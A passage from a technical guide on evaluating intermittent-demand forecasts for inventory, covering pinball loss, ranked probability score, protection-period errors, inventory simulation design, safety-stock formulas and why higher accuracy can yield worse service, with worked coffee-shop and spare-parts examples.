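| wMAPE | 100% | 140% | 233% |
| MASE | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| RMSSE | 0.85 | 0.71 | 1.29 |
| Pinball loss at 90% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

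Here α corresponds to the critical ratio, and the losses match too. With b and h again as the costs of a unit short and a unit left over, stocking x units costs b × (y − x) or h × (x − y). Setting α = b / (b + h) gives

newsvendor cost = (b + h) × pinball loss.

If a leftover unit costs h = 1 and a missed sale costs b = 9, stocking 0, 0.9 or 3 units of the monthly part would cost an average of 8.1, 6.3 or 2.1 a month, ten times the pinball losses in the table. *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (2024) sets the two unit costs to q and 1 − q, which makes the formulas for stocking cost and pinball loss identical. The MAE is also a stocking cost when a leftover unit costs as much as a missed sale.

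Pinball loss therefore measures accuracy and cost at the same time, but only under narrow conditions:

- Costs rise in proportion to the number of units short or left over. Liu, Letchford and Svetunkov, in *Newsvendor Problems*, prove that in this case choosing orders to minimise past newsvendor cost is equivalent to quantile regression, which fits a model by minimising pinball loss. They also explain why real costs often behave differently. A minor shortage may cost little while a major one damages the company's reputation, and a shop may be able to discount a small surplus but not a large one.
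- The quantile level equals the critical ratio. A low pinball loss at 50% doesn't guarantee a low cost for a company that stocks to 95%.
- The company can stock exactly the forecast quantity. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, describes a shop that sells 3 units in a week and has an empty shelf. A forecast of 4 is better than a forecast of 6, but if the product comes in packs of 8, the shop orders one pack either way. At one European retailer, shops could order only 168 of 929 SKUs singly, and 381 came in twelves.
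- One period's result doesn't affect the next period's costs. As with the newsvendor rule, the match is only approximate when sales are lost and deliveries are slow.
- The forecast covers the same span of demand as the order, and the data record what customers asked for rather than what the shop managed to sell.

To get a total cost for many items, the planner has to multiply each item's pinball loss by its own b + h before adding the results. M5 instead scaled the losses so that different series could be compared. This is reasonable for a competition, but the total is no longer an amount of money.

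### Scoring the whole distribution

A company that hasn't settled on a service target, or has different targets for different items, can score the entire probabilistic forecast. For whole-number demand, the ranked probability score (RPS) is

RPS = Σ (F(n) − 1[y ≤ n])², summed over n = 0, 1, 2, …

Here F(n) is the forecast probability that demand will be n or less, and 1[y ≤ n] is 1 if demand turned out to be n or less and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better, and the true distribution has the lowest score on average.

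For the monthly part, the true distribution has F(n) = 0.7 for n = 0, 1 and 2, and F(n) = 1 for n ≥ 3. Used as the forecast, it scores 3 × 0.3² = 0.27 in a month with no demand and 3 × 0.7² = 1.47 in a month with demand, for a long-run average of 0.63. A Poisson forecast with the correct mean of 0.9 averages 0.78 because its shape is wrong. A forecast that puts all its probability on zero averages 0.9, the same as its MAE. *Scaling-aware rating of Poisson-limited demand forecasts* explains that the score extends the MAE from single numbers to distributions.

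Point-forecast measures can miss differences in distribution shape that matter a great deal for stock. In a 2016 talk, *Assessing predictive count data distributions*, Kolassa compared two distributions that both had a median of 0 and a mean of 0.4. Demand above 3 was 34 times as likely under one as under the other.

Researchers disagree about whether stock planners should score the whole forecast distribution. *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand* (2023) describes both positions. Boylan and Syntetos warned in 2006 that doing so could mislead and that upper quantiles might suit inventory better, while Kolassa argued in 2016 that a single quantile may not be enough. The ranked probability score (RPS) equals twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels, so errors at the 10% quantile, which few companies would stock to, count as much as errors at the 90% quantile.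 Wang and colleagues compared nine forecasts on Walmart data, some of them combinations of others. At a 95% service target, the forecast with the lowest stocking cost had the worst RPS.

If the service target is known, the pinball loss at that level is the better measure. It needs a lot of data, because demand should exceed a 95% quantile forecast in only one period out of twenty. Two years of monthly figures for one item would contain about one such month, so planners usually have to pool many items.

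### Scoring over the protection period

Accuracy reports often score forecasts one month ahead, but an order has to cover demand over the whole protection period, which is the lead time plus the review period. The error that matters for stock is the total forecast for that period, as it stood when the planner placed the order, minus total demand in that period. Petropoulos and colleagues note that the variance of these errors leads directly to the amount of stock a company has to hold.

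Measuring errors over a longer horizon can change which model has the lower MAE. On monthly errors, the model that always forecasts zero had a lower MAE than the model that forecasts the true mean. Suppose the monthly part has a protection period of seven months, as in the spare-parts simulations of Chin and colleagues, and that demand in one month doesn't affect demand in the next. Total demand over the seven months then has a mean of 6.3 units and a median of 6. The zero forecast now has an MAE of 6.3, and the true-mean forecast has an MAE of 2.9.

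Planners can add up monthly means to get the mean for the protection period, but this doesn't work for medians or other quantiles. The 90% quantile of the part's seven-month demand is 12 units, but adding up its monthly 90% quantiles of 3 gives 21. Adding the monthly medians gives 0. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* makes the same point about sites, where the 95% quantile of total demand is almost always smaller than the sum of the quantiles for each site. A planner who needs a quantile for the protection period has to forecast the total directly or simulate demand month by month.

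A similar problem arises with the size of the errors. A common shortcut multiplies the standard deviation of one-period errors by the square root of the number of periods. For the coffee shop, a weekly figure of 13.5 bags becomes 13.5 × √3 = 23.4 bags over three weeks. This is right only if the weekly errors are unrelated. The shop makes all three weekly forecasts on the same Monday, from the same estimate of demand, so if the first is too low, the others probably are too. If the errors were identical in all three weeks, the standard deviation would be 3 × 13.5 = 40.5 bags. *Approximations for the Lead Time Variance* shows that such correlations exist even for some basic models of demand, and that the shortcut is inadequate in an inventory simulation. It recommends measuring errors over the whole lead time instead. *Beyond recency and magnitude* (2026), which compares six ways to set safety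 stock, measures them this way.

The errors should also come from the forecast that the planner used for the order. *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and heavy-tailed forecast errors* (2026) does this for products with a four-week lead time by adding up the errors for weeks 4 to 7 after each decision, once the order can take effect. For an order-up-to rule like the coffee shop's, the total must also include the errors from the earlier weeks, because demand in those weeks draws on the same stock. Successive four-week totals share three weeks of demand, so a year of weekly decisions gives 49 totals but only 13 that don't overlap. A year of data may therefore give less evidence of a difference between two models than it seems to.

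### Which measures to report together

No single measure is generally accepted for intermittent demand, according to *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013). In the 2016 talk, Kolassa advised companies that report the MAE, MAPE, wMAPE or MASE to report bias as well and to judge point forecasts by squared error, scaled if necessary. The combinations below follow that advice and add measures for stock.

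| Use of the forecast | Measures to report |
|---|---|
| Budgets, capacity and other plans that add up expected demand | Bias and RMSE, or RMSSE across many items |
| Summary for managers, fast-moving items only | wMAPE and bias |
| Setting stock to a known service target | Pinball loss at that quantile, and coverage |
| Setting stock when the target is undecided or varies | RPS, and pinball loss at two or three high quantiles |

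For stock decisions, all of these measures should use totals over the protection period. Coverage is the share of periods in which demand stayed at or below the quantile forecast. It shows whether the quantile is too high or too low, which the pinball loss doesn't. If a 95% quantile forecast covers only 90 of 100 separate periods, a standard statistical test would reject chance as the explanation. Coverage above the target isn't always a fault when demand comes in whole units. For example, the monthly part's 90% quantile is 3, which covers demand every month.

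A model that always forecasts zero is also worth including in the comparison. If it ranks near the top, the planner should change the measure before choosing a model.

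## Simulating the stock that each forecast would produce

Pinball loss matches the cost of stock only when one period's leftovers and shortages don't affect the next, which is rarely true of a shop that reorders every week. A planner can use an inventory simulation to find out what service and stock a forecast would have produced. The simulation runs past demand through the company's stocking rule, one period at a time, with the forecast as an input. A spreadsheet is enough for one item, but several details of the set-up can change which forecasting model performs best.

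### Replaying the past

The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. Split the history by date. The models learn from the earlier part, and the simulation runs on the later part.
2. At the first date of the later part, forecast demand over the protection period, using only data from before that date.
3. Set the order-up-to level from the forecast.
4. Receive any delivery that is due.
5. Meet the period's actual demand from stock.
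6. Count the units short and the units left over.
7. Add the new demand to the history, forecast again, update the order-up-to level and place the next order. Then move on one period and return to step 4.

Petropoulos and colleagues used this procedure on 334 monthly industry series from the M3 competition. They fitted their models to the first 36 months, forecast the next 12, added month 37 to the history, forecast again, and continued to the end of the data. Every series had at least 60 origins, the dates on which forecasters make a new forecast. The researchers couldn't use the competition entrants' forecasts, because those came from a single origin.

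The table shows five weeks for the coffee shop, which has a two-week lead time and reviews its stock every Monday. The shop forecasts with exponential smoothing, which here moves the weekly forecast a quarter of the way towards the latest week's demand. The order-up-to level is three weeks of forecast demand plus 30 bags of safety stock. The shop starts with a forecast of 40 bags a week, 55 bags on the shelf, 45 due on the second Monday and 50 due on the third. Customers who find the shelf empty go elsewhere, but the shop knows how many bags they wanted.

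| Week | Delivered | On the shelf | Demand | Short | Left over | New forecast | New order-up-to level | Ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 55 | 48 | 0 | 7 | 42 | 156 | 54 |
| 2 | 45 | 52 | 62 | 10 | 0 | 47 | 171 | 67 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 39 | 0 | 11 | 45 | 165 | 33 |
| 4 | 54 | 65 | 37 | 0 | 28 | 43 | 159 | 31 |
| 5 | 67 | 95 | 47 | 0 | 48 | 44 | 162 | 50 |

The shop ends week 1 with 7 bags left and 95 on the way, so it orders 54 on the Monday that begins week 2 to reach 156. Those bags arrive on the Monday of week 4. The busy second week raises the forecast, so the shop then orders 67 bags, which arrive in week 5, after demand has fallen back.

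Over the five weeks, the shop supplies 223 of the 233 bags requested, a fill rate of 96%. Four of the five weeks have no shortage, and an average of 19 bags are left at the end of each week. To compare a second model, the planner would run it through the same weeks from the same starting position.

### Setting the order-up-to level

The usual formula is

order-up-to level = M + z × σ,

where M is the forecast of total demand over the protection period, σ is the standard deviation of the errors in that total, and z is the safety factor. For a 90% cycle service level, z is 1.28, and the coffee shop's σ of 23.4 bags gives its 30 bags of safety stock. A simulation that orders exactly the point forecast, as some retail comparisons do, is using a z of 0.

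Petropoulos and colleagues recalculated σ every month from the errors made up to that point, so the simulation used only information that a real company would have had. The formula also assumes that errors follow a bell curve. The researchers give this assumption as one reason why the service a simulation achieves differs from its target, since real errors may not follow that curve and any curve fitted to past data is only approximate.

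The alternative is to set the stock level to a quantile forecast of total demand. For the part that sells 3 units in 30% of months, demand over a seven-month protection period has a mean of 6.3 units and a standard deviation of 3.6. For a 90% target, the formula gives 11 units, one fewer than the true 90% quantile. Customers always order three at a time, so 11 units fill only three orders, and the chance of getting through the period without a shortage is 87%. A twelfth unit raises that chance to 97%.

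Quantiles also have a drawback for slow-moving items. If the chance of no demand is greater than the service target, the quantile is zero and the company stocks nothing. Chin and colleagues tested a model that forecasts separately whether a demand will occur and how large it will be. With a 70% target, its quantile was zero for 61% of the parts.

### One safety factor, or one for each model

Using the same safety factor for every model shows what would happen if a company replaced its forecast and changed nothing else. Tuning the factor separately for each model shows what the model could achieve once planners had adjusted the stocking rule to suit it. The results can differ greatly because a model that underestimates demand leads to too little stock under a common factor, and a higher factor can make up for some of the shortfall.

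Chin and colleagues ranked their 38 methods by accuracy and by the share of customer orders completed, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and −1 would mean they were exactly reversed. The correlation was −0.56 when all methods used a common safety factor. It weakened to −0.28, which could be due to chance, when each method used the factor that minimised its own cost, and was −0.38 when each used the factor that maximised its service. The study's main result therefore depends partly on using a common factor.

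Even a common factor doesn't isolate the effect of the point forecast, because the factor multiplies σ, and each method in this study estimated σ in its own way. One method could lead to more stock than another because it forecast more demand or because it estimated a larger spread of errors.

The estimate of σ also depends on which data are used, because a model's errors are usually smaller on the data used to fit it than on new data. *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning* (Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow, 2019) cites evidence that the two sets of errors can differ considerably. If σ is estimated from the fitting data, a flexible model that fits the past very closely may receive too little safety stock, which makes its forecasts look worse than they are. The simulation in *Approximations for the Lead Time Variance* avoids this by fitting each model to 100 periods and estimating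 σ only from forecasts of later periods.

### Unmet demand, starting stock and deliveries

Suppose the ten customers who went without coffee in week 2 had waited instead. The shop would have ordered 77 bags that week instead of 67. Ten bags of week 3's delivery would have gone to those customers, leaving 40 for everyone else. Demand in week 3 was 39, so 40 bags would have been just enough. If demand had been 45, the shop would have run short again, whereas with lost sales it would have had five bags left. The same forecast can therefore give worse service when customers wait, because serving them uses stock meant for the next week.

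Starting stock affects the results most when the test is short and deliveries are slow. Chin and colleagues started with the full order-up-to level on the shelf and nothing on order. The lead time was six months and the test data covered twelve months, so no delivery could arrive in the first half of the test. Methods with higher forecasts also started with more stock.

Tan, Paul and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Inventory Overstocking*, measured how starting with a full shelf affects the stock level needed in a short test. They calculated the order-up-to level that would give a 90% fill rate in the long run with a lead time of three periods. Over a test of ten periods, a level 8% lower would have been enough to reach that fill rate if the shelf started full, but the level could have been only 2.5% lower if the test started from a typical mix of stock and outstanding orders.

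One remedy is to run the simulation for a warm-up period and discard the results from it. *Approximations for the Lead Time Variance* uses a warm-up of 200 periods. Few companies have that much history, so a planner may have to start every model with the actual stock and outstanding orders from the first day of the test. The end of the test also needs care. Szabłowski describes how the simulation in the VN2 contest continued for two weeks after the last round so that the final orders could arrive.

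Researchers also count lead time differently. If an order placed at the end of one month arrives at the start of the next, Tan and colleagues call the lead time 0 and Petropoulos and colleagues call it 1. A planner who copied a lead time from one simulation into the other would get the protection period wrong by one period. For the coffee shop, that would change the order-up-to level by 40 bags, not counting any change to the safety stock. These simulations also keep the lead time constant, so their results leave out the shortages that late deliveries cause.

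When customers refuse partial deliveries, more stock can reduce the share of orders completed. Suppose three such customers ask for 5, 2 and 2 units, in that order. A depot with 4 units turns away the first customer and serves the other two, completing two-thirds of the orders. A depot with 5 units serves only the first, completing one-third. Chin and colleagues warn that, for this reason, a higher order-up-to level doesn't guarantee better service in their simulation. If customers accepted whatever was available, the larger stock would supply 5 units instead of 4.

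### Errors that add up over the lead time

The coffee shop's σ of 23.4 bags came from the square-root shortcut, which assumes that the errors in the three weeks are unrelated. *On the Calculation of Safety Stocks when Demand is Forecasted* (Prak, Teunter and Syntetos, 2017) shows why these errors are related even when demand in one week is unrelated to demand in the next.

Suppose demand y varies around a steady mean μ with variance s², and the planner's estimate of that mean is m. Over L periods, the gap between total demand and the total forecast is

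Σ (y − μ) + L × (μ − m).

The first term is random variation, and some of it cancels out as good weeks offset bad ones. The second is the planner's mistake about the mean, which is the same every week and so never cancels. The variance of the total is therefore

L × s² + L² × Var(m).

Multiplying the one-period error variance by L gives only L × s² + L × Var(m). Some planners use the variance of demand instead of the variance of the errors, which leaves out the Var(m) term. If m is an average of the last n periods, then Var(m) = s²/n, and the correct safety stock is √(1 + L/n) times the amount based on demand variance. For a three-week protection period, the correct safety stock is 12% higher with a 12-week average and 32% higher with a four-week average.

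Prak and colleagues simulated an item with a four-period lead time and a 95% cycle service target. When they forecast with an eight-period average, scaling up the one-period errors gave 92% service and scaling up demand variance gave 89%. Even with 52 periods of data, service was about one percentage point below target, so there were roughly 20% more stockouts than planned. These figures are for a planner who knows the true variance of demand. If the planner must estimate the variance too, the safety factor should come from Student's t distribution, which allows for the extra uncertainty. With eight observations, the factor for 95% service rises from 1.64 to 1.89.

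If the underlying level of demand drifts, the errors are related for another reason, because a change in the first week carries over into the following weeks. Kourentzes and colleagues use a formula for this case. For exponential smoothing that moves a fraction a of the way towards the latest demand, the variance over L periods is

L × σ₁² × [1 + a(L − 1) + a²(L − 1)(2L − 1)/6],

where σ₁ is the standard deviation of one-period errors. With the coffee shop's a of 0.25, the three-week figure is 29.6 bags instead of 23.4, and the safety stock for 90% service should be 38 bags instead of 30.

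The shortcut distorts comparisons between models because it understates the safety stock more for some than for others. With steady demand and a lead time of six periods, safety stock based on demand variance should be 15% higher for smoothing with a = 0.1 and 43% higher with a = 0.3. The model that reacts more to recent demand therefore has the larger shortage, and its poor service can look like a fault in its forecasts. A planner should suspect the shortcut if nearly every model misses its service target and the most reactive models miss it by the most.

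*Approximations for the Lead Time Variance* compares the shortcut with the standard deviation of total errors over past protection periods, in a simulation that deliberately used the wrong forecasting model. The target was 95% cycle service, and the protection period was three periods. When demand varied around a stable level, the shortcut missed the target by 8.8 percentage points and the method based on total errors missed it by 1.1. When the level drifted, they missed by 23.3 and 7.9 points. Using total errors gave better service because it led to more stock, and with an 85% target and a six-period protection period, service overshot the target by about 5 points. Measuring total errors therefore helps a company hit its service target, but neither method was clearly better when lost sales were plotted against stock.

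Chin and colleagues used the shortcut over seven months, which could explain some of the poor service from the more accurate methods, but probably not most of it. When they instead stocked a quantile of each method's forecast distribution, the negative correlation between accuracy and service strengthened from −0.59 to −0.70 on their item-level measure.

### Demand hidden by stockouts

In week 2, the coffee shop's customers wanted 62 bags, but the till would have recorded only 52 because the shop ran out. Suppose one model had forecast 50 bags for that week and another 60. Measured against the till, the forecast of 50 looks better, with an error of 2 bags rather than 8, even though it missed real demand by 12 bags and the forecast of 60 missed it by only 2.

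A simulation that treats till records as demand favours the same model. If another model's forecast would have put 62 bags on the shelf, the simulation records 52 sold and 10 unsold. It counts the 10 as excess stock and leaves out the additional customers who would have been served. According to Szabłowski, the problem is worst for fast-selling products and for short peaks in sales that a stockout cut off.

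One sign of this fault is that the simulated service is much better than the service customers received from a similar amount of stock. Another is a run of weeks in which sales exactly equal the stock available. A contractor that records every request, including those it can't fill, has much less of this problem. A shop needs records of its stock as well as its sales, preferably daily, because a weekly check may not show that the shelf was empty from Thursday to Saturday.

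Treating out-of-stock periods as missing works for training and for accuracy scores, but a simulation can't skip a week, so it needs an estimate of what customers would have bought. That estimate shouldn't come from one of the models being compared, since this would favour that model. Running the simulation with both a low and a high estimate is also useful. If the best model differs between the two runs, the data aren't enough to tell which model is best.

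### Tuning on the test period

A planner who tries several safety factors on last year's demand, keeps the best one and reports last year's service is using information that nobody had at the time. The same is true of choosing among many models. Suppose 20 models are equally good, but chance shifts each one's measured service independently, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of the 20 will then appear to beat the average by almost 4 points.

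Chin and colleagues acknowledge this problem in one of their experiments. They multiplied a model's forecasts by 1.39 to remove most of its bias, but they calculated this factor from demand in the evaluation period. They note that a company would have to set the factor on a separate, earlier period. The separately tuned safety factors in their main comparison seem to have the same weakness, because they describe choosing them on the full set of orders and mention no separate tuning period.

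The remedy is to divide the history into three parts, for fitting the models, tuning them and running the final test. Szabłowski set aside the last 18 weeks for testing and used the most recent 10% of the remaining weeks to choose settings. Kourentzes and colleagues had 173 weeks of sales for 229 household and personal-care products. They kept the last 52 weeks for the test and chose the smoothing settings by simulating inventory over the earlier weeks. If a model hits its target almost exactly in the tuning period but misses it afterwards, the tuning probably fitted chance events.

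### Fill rates over a short window

Fill rates from a short test are noisy. The part with demand in 30% of months has three or four demands in a typical year, so missing one lowers its fill rate by 25 to 33 percentage points. *Measuring item fill-rate performance in a finite horizon* (2005) treats the fill rate over a fixed period as a random variable for this reason. A supplier whose stock is sufficient in the long run can still miss a quarterly target and pay a penalty.

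The average of these short-term figures is also too high. *On a single item fill rate for a finite horizon* (2003) shows that when demand is steady and independent from one period to the next, the expected fill rate over a limited period is higher than the long-run formula gives. Suppose a shop supplies all 50 units requested in a quiet quarter and 120 of the 150 requested in a busy one. Its quarterly fill rates are 100% and 80%, which average 90%, but over the half-year it supplied 170 of 200 units, or 85%. The average is higher because it counts both quarters equally, even though demand in the busy quarter was three times as large.

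Tan and colleagues extended this result to items with a lead time. In one example with a lead time of three periods and a full shelf at the start, stock that would give a 90% fill rate in the long run gave an average of 92.7% over 15 periods. The gap between the two rates was larger for lower targets, shorter tests and longer lead times. In another example, stock that would give an 80% fill rate in the long run gave about 88% over ten periods.

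These calculations assume that the company knows the true distribution of demand. In a simulation with real forecasts, ignoring the correlation between forecast errors lowers service, while a short test period raises the average fill rate. These two effects can offset each other, so a model can come close to its target despite both problems.

Items with no demand during the test need a separate rule. On the item-level measure that Chin and colleagues used, a part that nobody requested scores 100%, even if the depot has none in stock. A part with a 10% chance of demand each month, independent of other months, has a 28% chance of going a whole year without any.

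To reduce these problems, the planner can divide total units supplied by total units demanded across all periods and items. Starting the test a month earlier or later shows how much the result depends on the dates. The planner can also compare the models on random samples of items and count how often their ranking changes.

### What a report should state

Someone who wants to repeat a simulation needs to know:

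- **Data:** the number of items, the dates used for fitting, tuning and testing, any items left out, and the treatment of out-of-stock periods.
- **Forecasts:** the software, version and settings for each model, and how often the models were refitted. Petropoulos and colleagues list the exact software function behind each of their forecasts.
- **Stocking rule:** the formula, the service target and which measure it refers to, the source of σ, and whether the models shared a safety factor.
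- **Timing:** the lead time, the review interval, and the order in which deliveries, demand and new orders occur.
- **Start and end:** the opening stock and outstanding orders, the length of any warm-up, and what happened to orders still on their way at the end.
- **Customers and suppliers:** whether unmet demand waits or is lost, whether customers accept part of an order, and whether suppliers can deliver part of one.
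- **Results:** the achieved service and average stock for every model, the formula for each measure, and some indication of how much the results could vary by chance.

*Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of truck parts. The researchers trained their models on two years of artificial demand and tested them on a third year. In the simulation, every part has the same price, lead time and opening stock, and the supplier has unlimited capacity and always ships complete orders. Their industrial partner didn't allow them to publish its data, so they released the software and the artificial demand. Chin and colleagues also released artificial data, designed to resemble the contractor's. The item-level correlation between accuracy and service was −0.47 on the artificial data and −0.58 on the real data, so outsiders can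 check the direction of the result but not its exact size.

A report should also say what happened when a model failed to produce a forecast. If the software substitutes a moving average without reporting it, the failed model gets the moving average's score. Chin and colleagues logged every failure and allowed no substitutes. On the Royal Air Force data, five of their seven deep-learning methods produced forecasts for only some of the parts, so the study excluded them from the accuracy ranking.

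## Why a more accurate forecast can give worse service

Accuracy and service rank forecasting models in the same order under a few textbook assumptions: each model's errors in total demand over the protection period average zero, are normally distributed and have a known standard deviation σ. The safety stock is then z × σ, where z depends only on the target cycle service level, so a model that cuts σ by 10% also cuts safety stock by 10% at the same service level. For the coffee shop, σ would fall from 23.4 bags to 21.1 and the safety stock from 30 bags to 27. If the shop kept all 30 bags, its cycle service level would rise from 90% to 92%.

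The accuracy measures would improve by the same proportion, because under these assumptions the RMSE equals σ and the MAE is about 0.8σ. Real comparisons sometimes come close to this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on Walmart food products and charged five times as much for a unit short as for a unit left over. The model with the lowest RMSE had the second-lowest cost, less than 1% above the cheapest.

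But the assumptions often fail. *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors* (Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña, 2026) tested them on 153 products of a consumer-goods company. For about half the products, an error in one week tended to repeat in the next. For 47%, the spread of the errors depended on the size of the forecast, and for 31%, a statistical test rejected the assumption that errors follow a bell curve. The forecasts also tended to be too high.

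### Bias as unrecorded safety stock

Suppose two models have the same σ but different mean forecasts per period, m₁ and m₂. If the protection period is P, their order-up-to levels are P × m₁ + zσ and P × m₂ + zσ. The safety stocks cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

difference in order-up-to level = P × (m₁ − m₂).

Suppose the coffee shop sells an average of 40 bags a week, and one model forecasts 37 while another forecasts 45. The random errors have the same spread in both, but the first forecast is closer to average sales, so the first model is more accurate on both MAE and RMSE. With 30 bags of safety stock, the order-up-to level is 3 × 37 + 30 = 141 bags with the first model and 165 with the second. The cycle service level is 82% with the more accurate model and 97% with the less accurate one.

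The planner's records show 30 bags of safety stock with both models, but the shop actually holds 21 bags above expected demand with the first model and 45 with the second. If the shop replaced the second model with an unbiased one, service would fall from 97% to 90%, even though the forecast would be better and the recorded safety stock would still be 30 bags.

Chin and colleagues give the same formula for the difference in stock targets. In a sample of 500 of the contractor's parts, Croston's method overforecast demand over twelve months by an average of 8.9 units per part. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model and one of the more accurate methods, underforecast it by 8.3. To isolate the effect of the forecast's level, the researchers multiplied TimesFM's forecasts by a constant and left its estimate of σ unchanged. Cutting every forecast by a quarter reduced the scaled error from 0.945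 to 0.859, but also reduced the share of periods with demand in which the depot supplied a part in full, from 63.6% to 58.5%.

A planner who calculates σ as the RMSE of past errors can also count a bias twice, because the RMSE includes the bias as well as the random variation. For the model that forecasts 45, the bias over three weeks is 15 bags, so the RMSE is √(23.4² + 15²) = 27.8 bags and the safety stock rises from 30 bags to 36. The shop then holds 15 extra bags because the forecast is too high and another 6 because the RMSE includes the same bias. For the model that forecasts 37, the low forecast removes 9 bags from stock and the larger σ adds back only 2.

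A less accurate forecast can give better service without predicting higher demand. Kourentzes and colleagues chose the settings of an exponential smoothing model by simulating its effect on inventory, instead of minimising its squared errors. With a three-week lead time and a 95% target, the new settings made errors in total lead-time demand about 9% larger but reduced the average size of the bias by 48%. For the same amount of stock, they left less demand unmet. Random errors partly cancel from week to week, but a persistent bias repeatedly leaves some items short while stock of others builds up.

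### One purchase for six months

Accuracy measures such as MAE and RMSE count a unit of over-forecasting the same as a unit of under-forecasting, even when one costs much more than the other. Suppose a ship takes spare parts on a six-month voyage and can't buy more on the way. In each month, the crew needs 3 units of one part with probability 0.3 and otherwise none. Over the voyage, they need an average of 5.4 units:

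| Units needed | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 11.8% | 30.3% | 32.4% | 18.5% | 6.0% | 1.1% |

One model forecasts 6 units for the voyage and another forecasts 9. If the ship carries exactly the forecast amount, the long-run results are:

| | Forecast and stock of 6 | Forecast and stock of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 2.63 | 4.09 |
| Expected units short | 1.01 | 0.25 |
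| Expected units left over | 1.61 | 3.85 |
| Fill rate | 81% | 95% |
| Chance of no shortage | 74% | 93% |

The forecast of 6 is the median demand, so it has the lowest possible MAE. Because the ship stocks the forecast amount, the MAE is the expected shortage plus the expected leftovers. Carrying three more units reduces the expected shortage by 0.77 units and increases the expected leftovers by 2.23, so the MAE rises by about 1.5 units even though the crew is better supplied.

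The crew needs the extra units on only 26% of voyages. Carrying them is worthwhile if a one-unit shortage costs more than about 2.9 times as much as a leftover unit. If a shortage costs 9 per unit and a leftover costs 1, the average cost is 10.7 with 6 units on board and 6.1 with 9. If both cost 1, the smaller stock is better. The higher forecast is probably the better choice for a part the engine can't run without, but not for a spare lampshade.

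Judging the models by service alone would be just as misleading. A forecast of 18 units would give a fill rate of 100%, because the crew can never need more than that, but the ship would return with an average of 12.6 unused units.

Models with the same MAE can also lead to different inventory costs. In the truck-parts simulation by Fukuhara and colleagues, two machine-learning models both had an MAE of 0.43, but total inventory cost was about 9% higher with one than with the other.

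### Errors in months without demand

Now suppose a depot stocks the same part and forecasts its demand every month. The correct mean forecast is 0.9 units. The error is 0.9 in a month with no demand and 2.1 in a month when someone needs three units, so the MAE is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 2.1 = 0.63 + 0.63 = 1.26.

Half of the error comes from months with no demand for the part. A monthly accuracy score counts the 0.9 units forecast for each of those months as error, but a part bought for one of them is still on the shelf when a customer wants it the next month.

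In the data used by Chin and colleagues, months without demand accounted for 53–54% of the absolute error of Croston's method and its bias-corrected version, compared with about 26% for a naive forecast that repeats the previous month's demand. The researchers note that over-forecasting in quiet months can offset under-forecasting when demand jumps.

Monthly accuracy scores also penalise a forecast for being slightly early. Suppose a model forecasts 3 units for February and none for March, but the customer orders the 3 units in March. The forecast is off by 3 units in each month, for a total absolute error of 6, while a forecast of zero for both months would have a total error of only 3. Yet a depot using the first forecast would have had the parts ready, after storing them for a few weeks, while a depot using the second would have had none. *A New Metric for Lumpy and Intermittent Demand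 Forecasts* (2020) proposes an error measure that tracks stock and outstanding orders over time and penalises both storage and missed opportunities.

This argument applies only to goods that can be sold later. A bakery can't sell Monday's surplus bread on Thursday, and a spare part may never sell if the customer is about to scrap the machine it fits. In those cases, over-forecasting in quiet periods is as wasteful as the accuracy score suggests.

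### A good mean and a poor tail

A safety stock depends on the probability of unusually high demand, which a model can get wrong even if it forecasts the mean perfectly. For example, two models for the ship could both have the correct mean of 5.4 units. One assumes that the crew needs units one at a time, at random, which gives a Poisson distribution. The other assumes, correctly, that they need three at a time. A score based on the mean forecast would be the same for both models.

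A 90% target requires 8 units under the Poisson model and 9 under the correct model. Because the crew needs three at a time, carrying 8 has the same 74% chance of preventing a shortage as carrying 6. Carrying 9 raises the chance to 93%. *Accuracy and Its Implications*, a chapter of Boylan and Syntetos's book on intermittent demand, makes the general point that the choice of distribution, like the choice of forecasting method, affects an inventory system.

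Fernández-Palacios and colleagues show that stock can depend on how a company treats forecast errors, even when the point forecasts, and therefore their accuracy scores, stay the same. The company they studied had been scaling up the standard deviation of its weekly errors. The researchers instead measured errors over four-week totals, fitted a separate distribution for each product and let the spread change with the size of the forecast. In a simulation of the following year, their method reduced average stock by 9.9% with no statistically significant fall in the fill rate, although the share of weeks without a stockout declined slightly.

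### Averages over many items

A planner usually compares models by their average error over thousands of items, and the items that dominate the average may not be the ones that matter most for service. Suppose a depot supplies 1,000 seals and 2 pumps a month. One model has an MAE of 90 for seals and 2 for pumps, because it always forecasts zero pumps. Another has an MAE of 100 for seals and 1 for pumps. The first model is more accurate by wMAPE, at 9.2% compared with 10.1%. But a depot that stocked by its forecasts might never have a pump, and mechanics couldn't finish any repair that needed one.

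Scaling errors gives every item the same weight, which stops fast-selling items from dominating the average but makes an unimportant washer count as much as an essential pump. The method of averaging can also change which model ranks first. Chin and colleagues found that the weighted moving average ranked first when they scaled each part's errors and then averaged them, but pretrained models ranked first when they added up the errors before scaling, on a slightly larger set of parts.

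Weighting each item's error by the cost of running out would bring the average closer to what the company cares about. But the weighted average still wouldn't show whether the shortages fall on the same customer orders, and the complete-order fill rate depends on that.

### The harm in raising a forecast

Because a high forecast can improve service, a planner may be tempted to raise every forecast by, say, 20%. The coffee shop would then forecast 48 bags a week instead of 40, and its order-up-to level would rise by 3 × 8 = 24 bags. The shop would buy those bags once and keep them as extra stock, because later orders would only replace what it sold.

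The damage is greater for anyone who uses the forecast without checking it against stock. A roaster that produced 48 bags every week would have 416 unsold bags after a year. A finance department would budget for 20% more revenue than the shop was likely to earn, and a warehouse might hire people to handle goods that never arrived.

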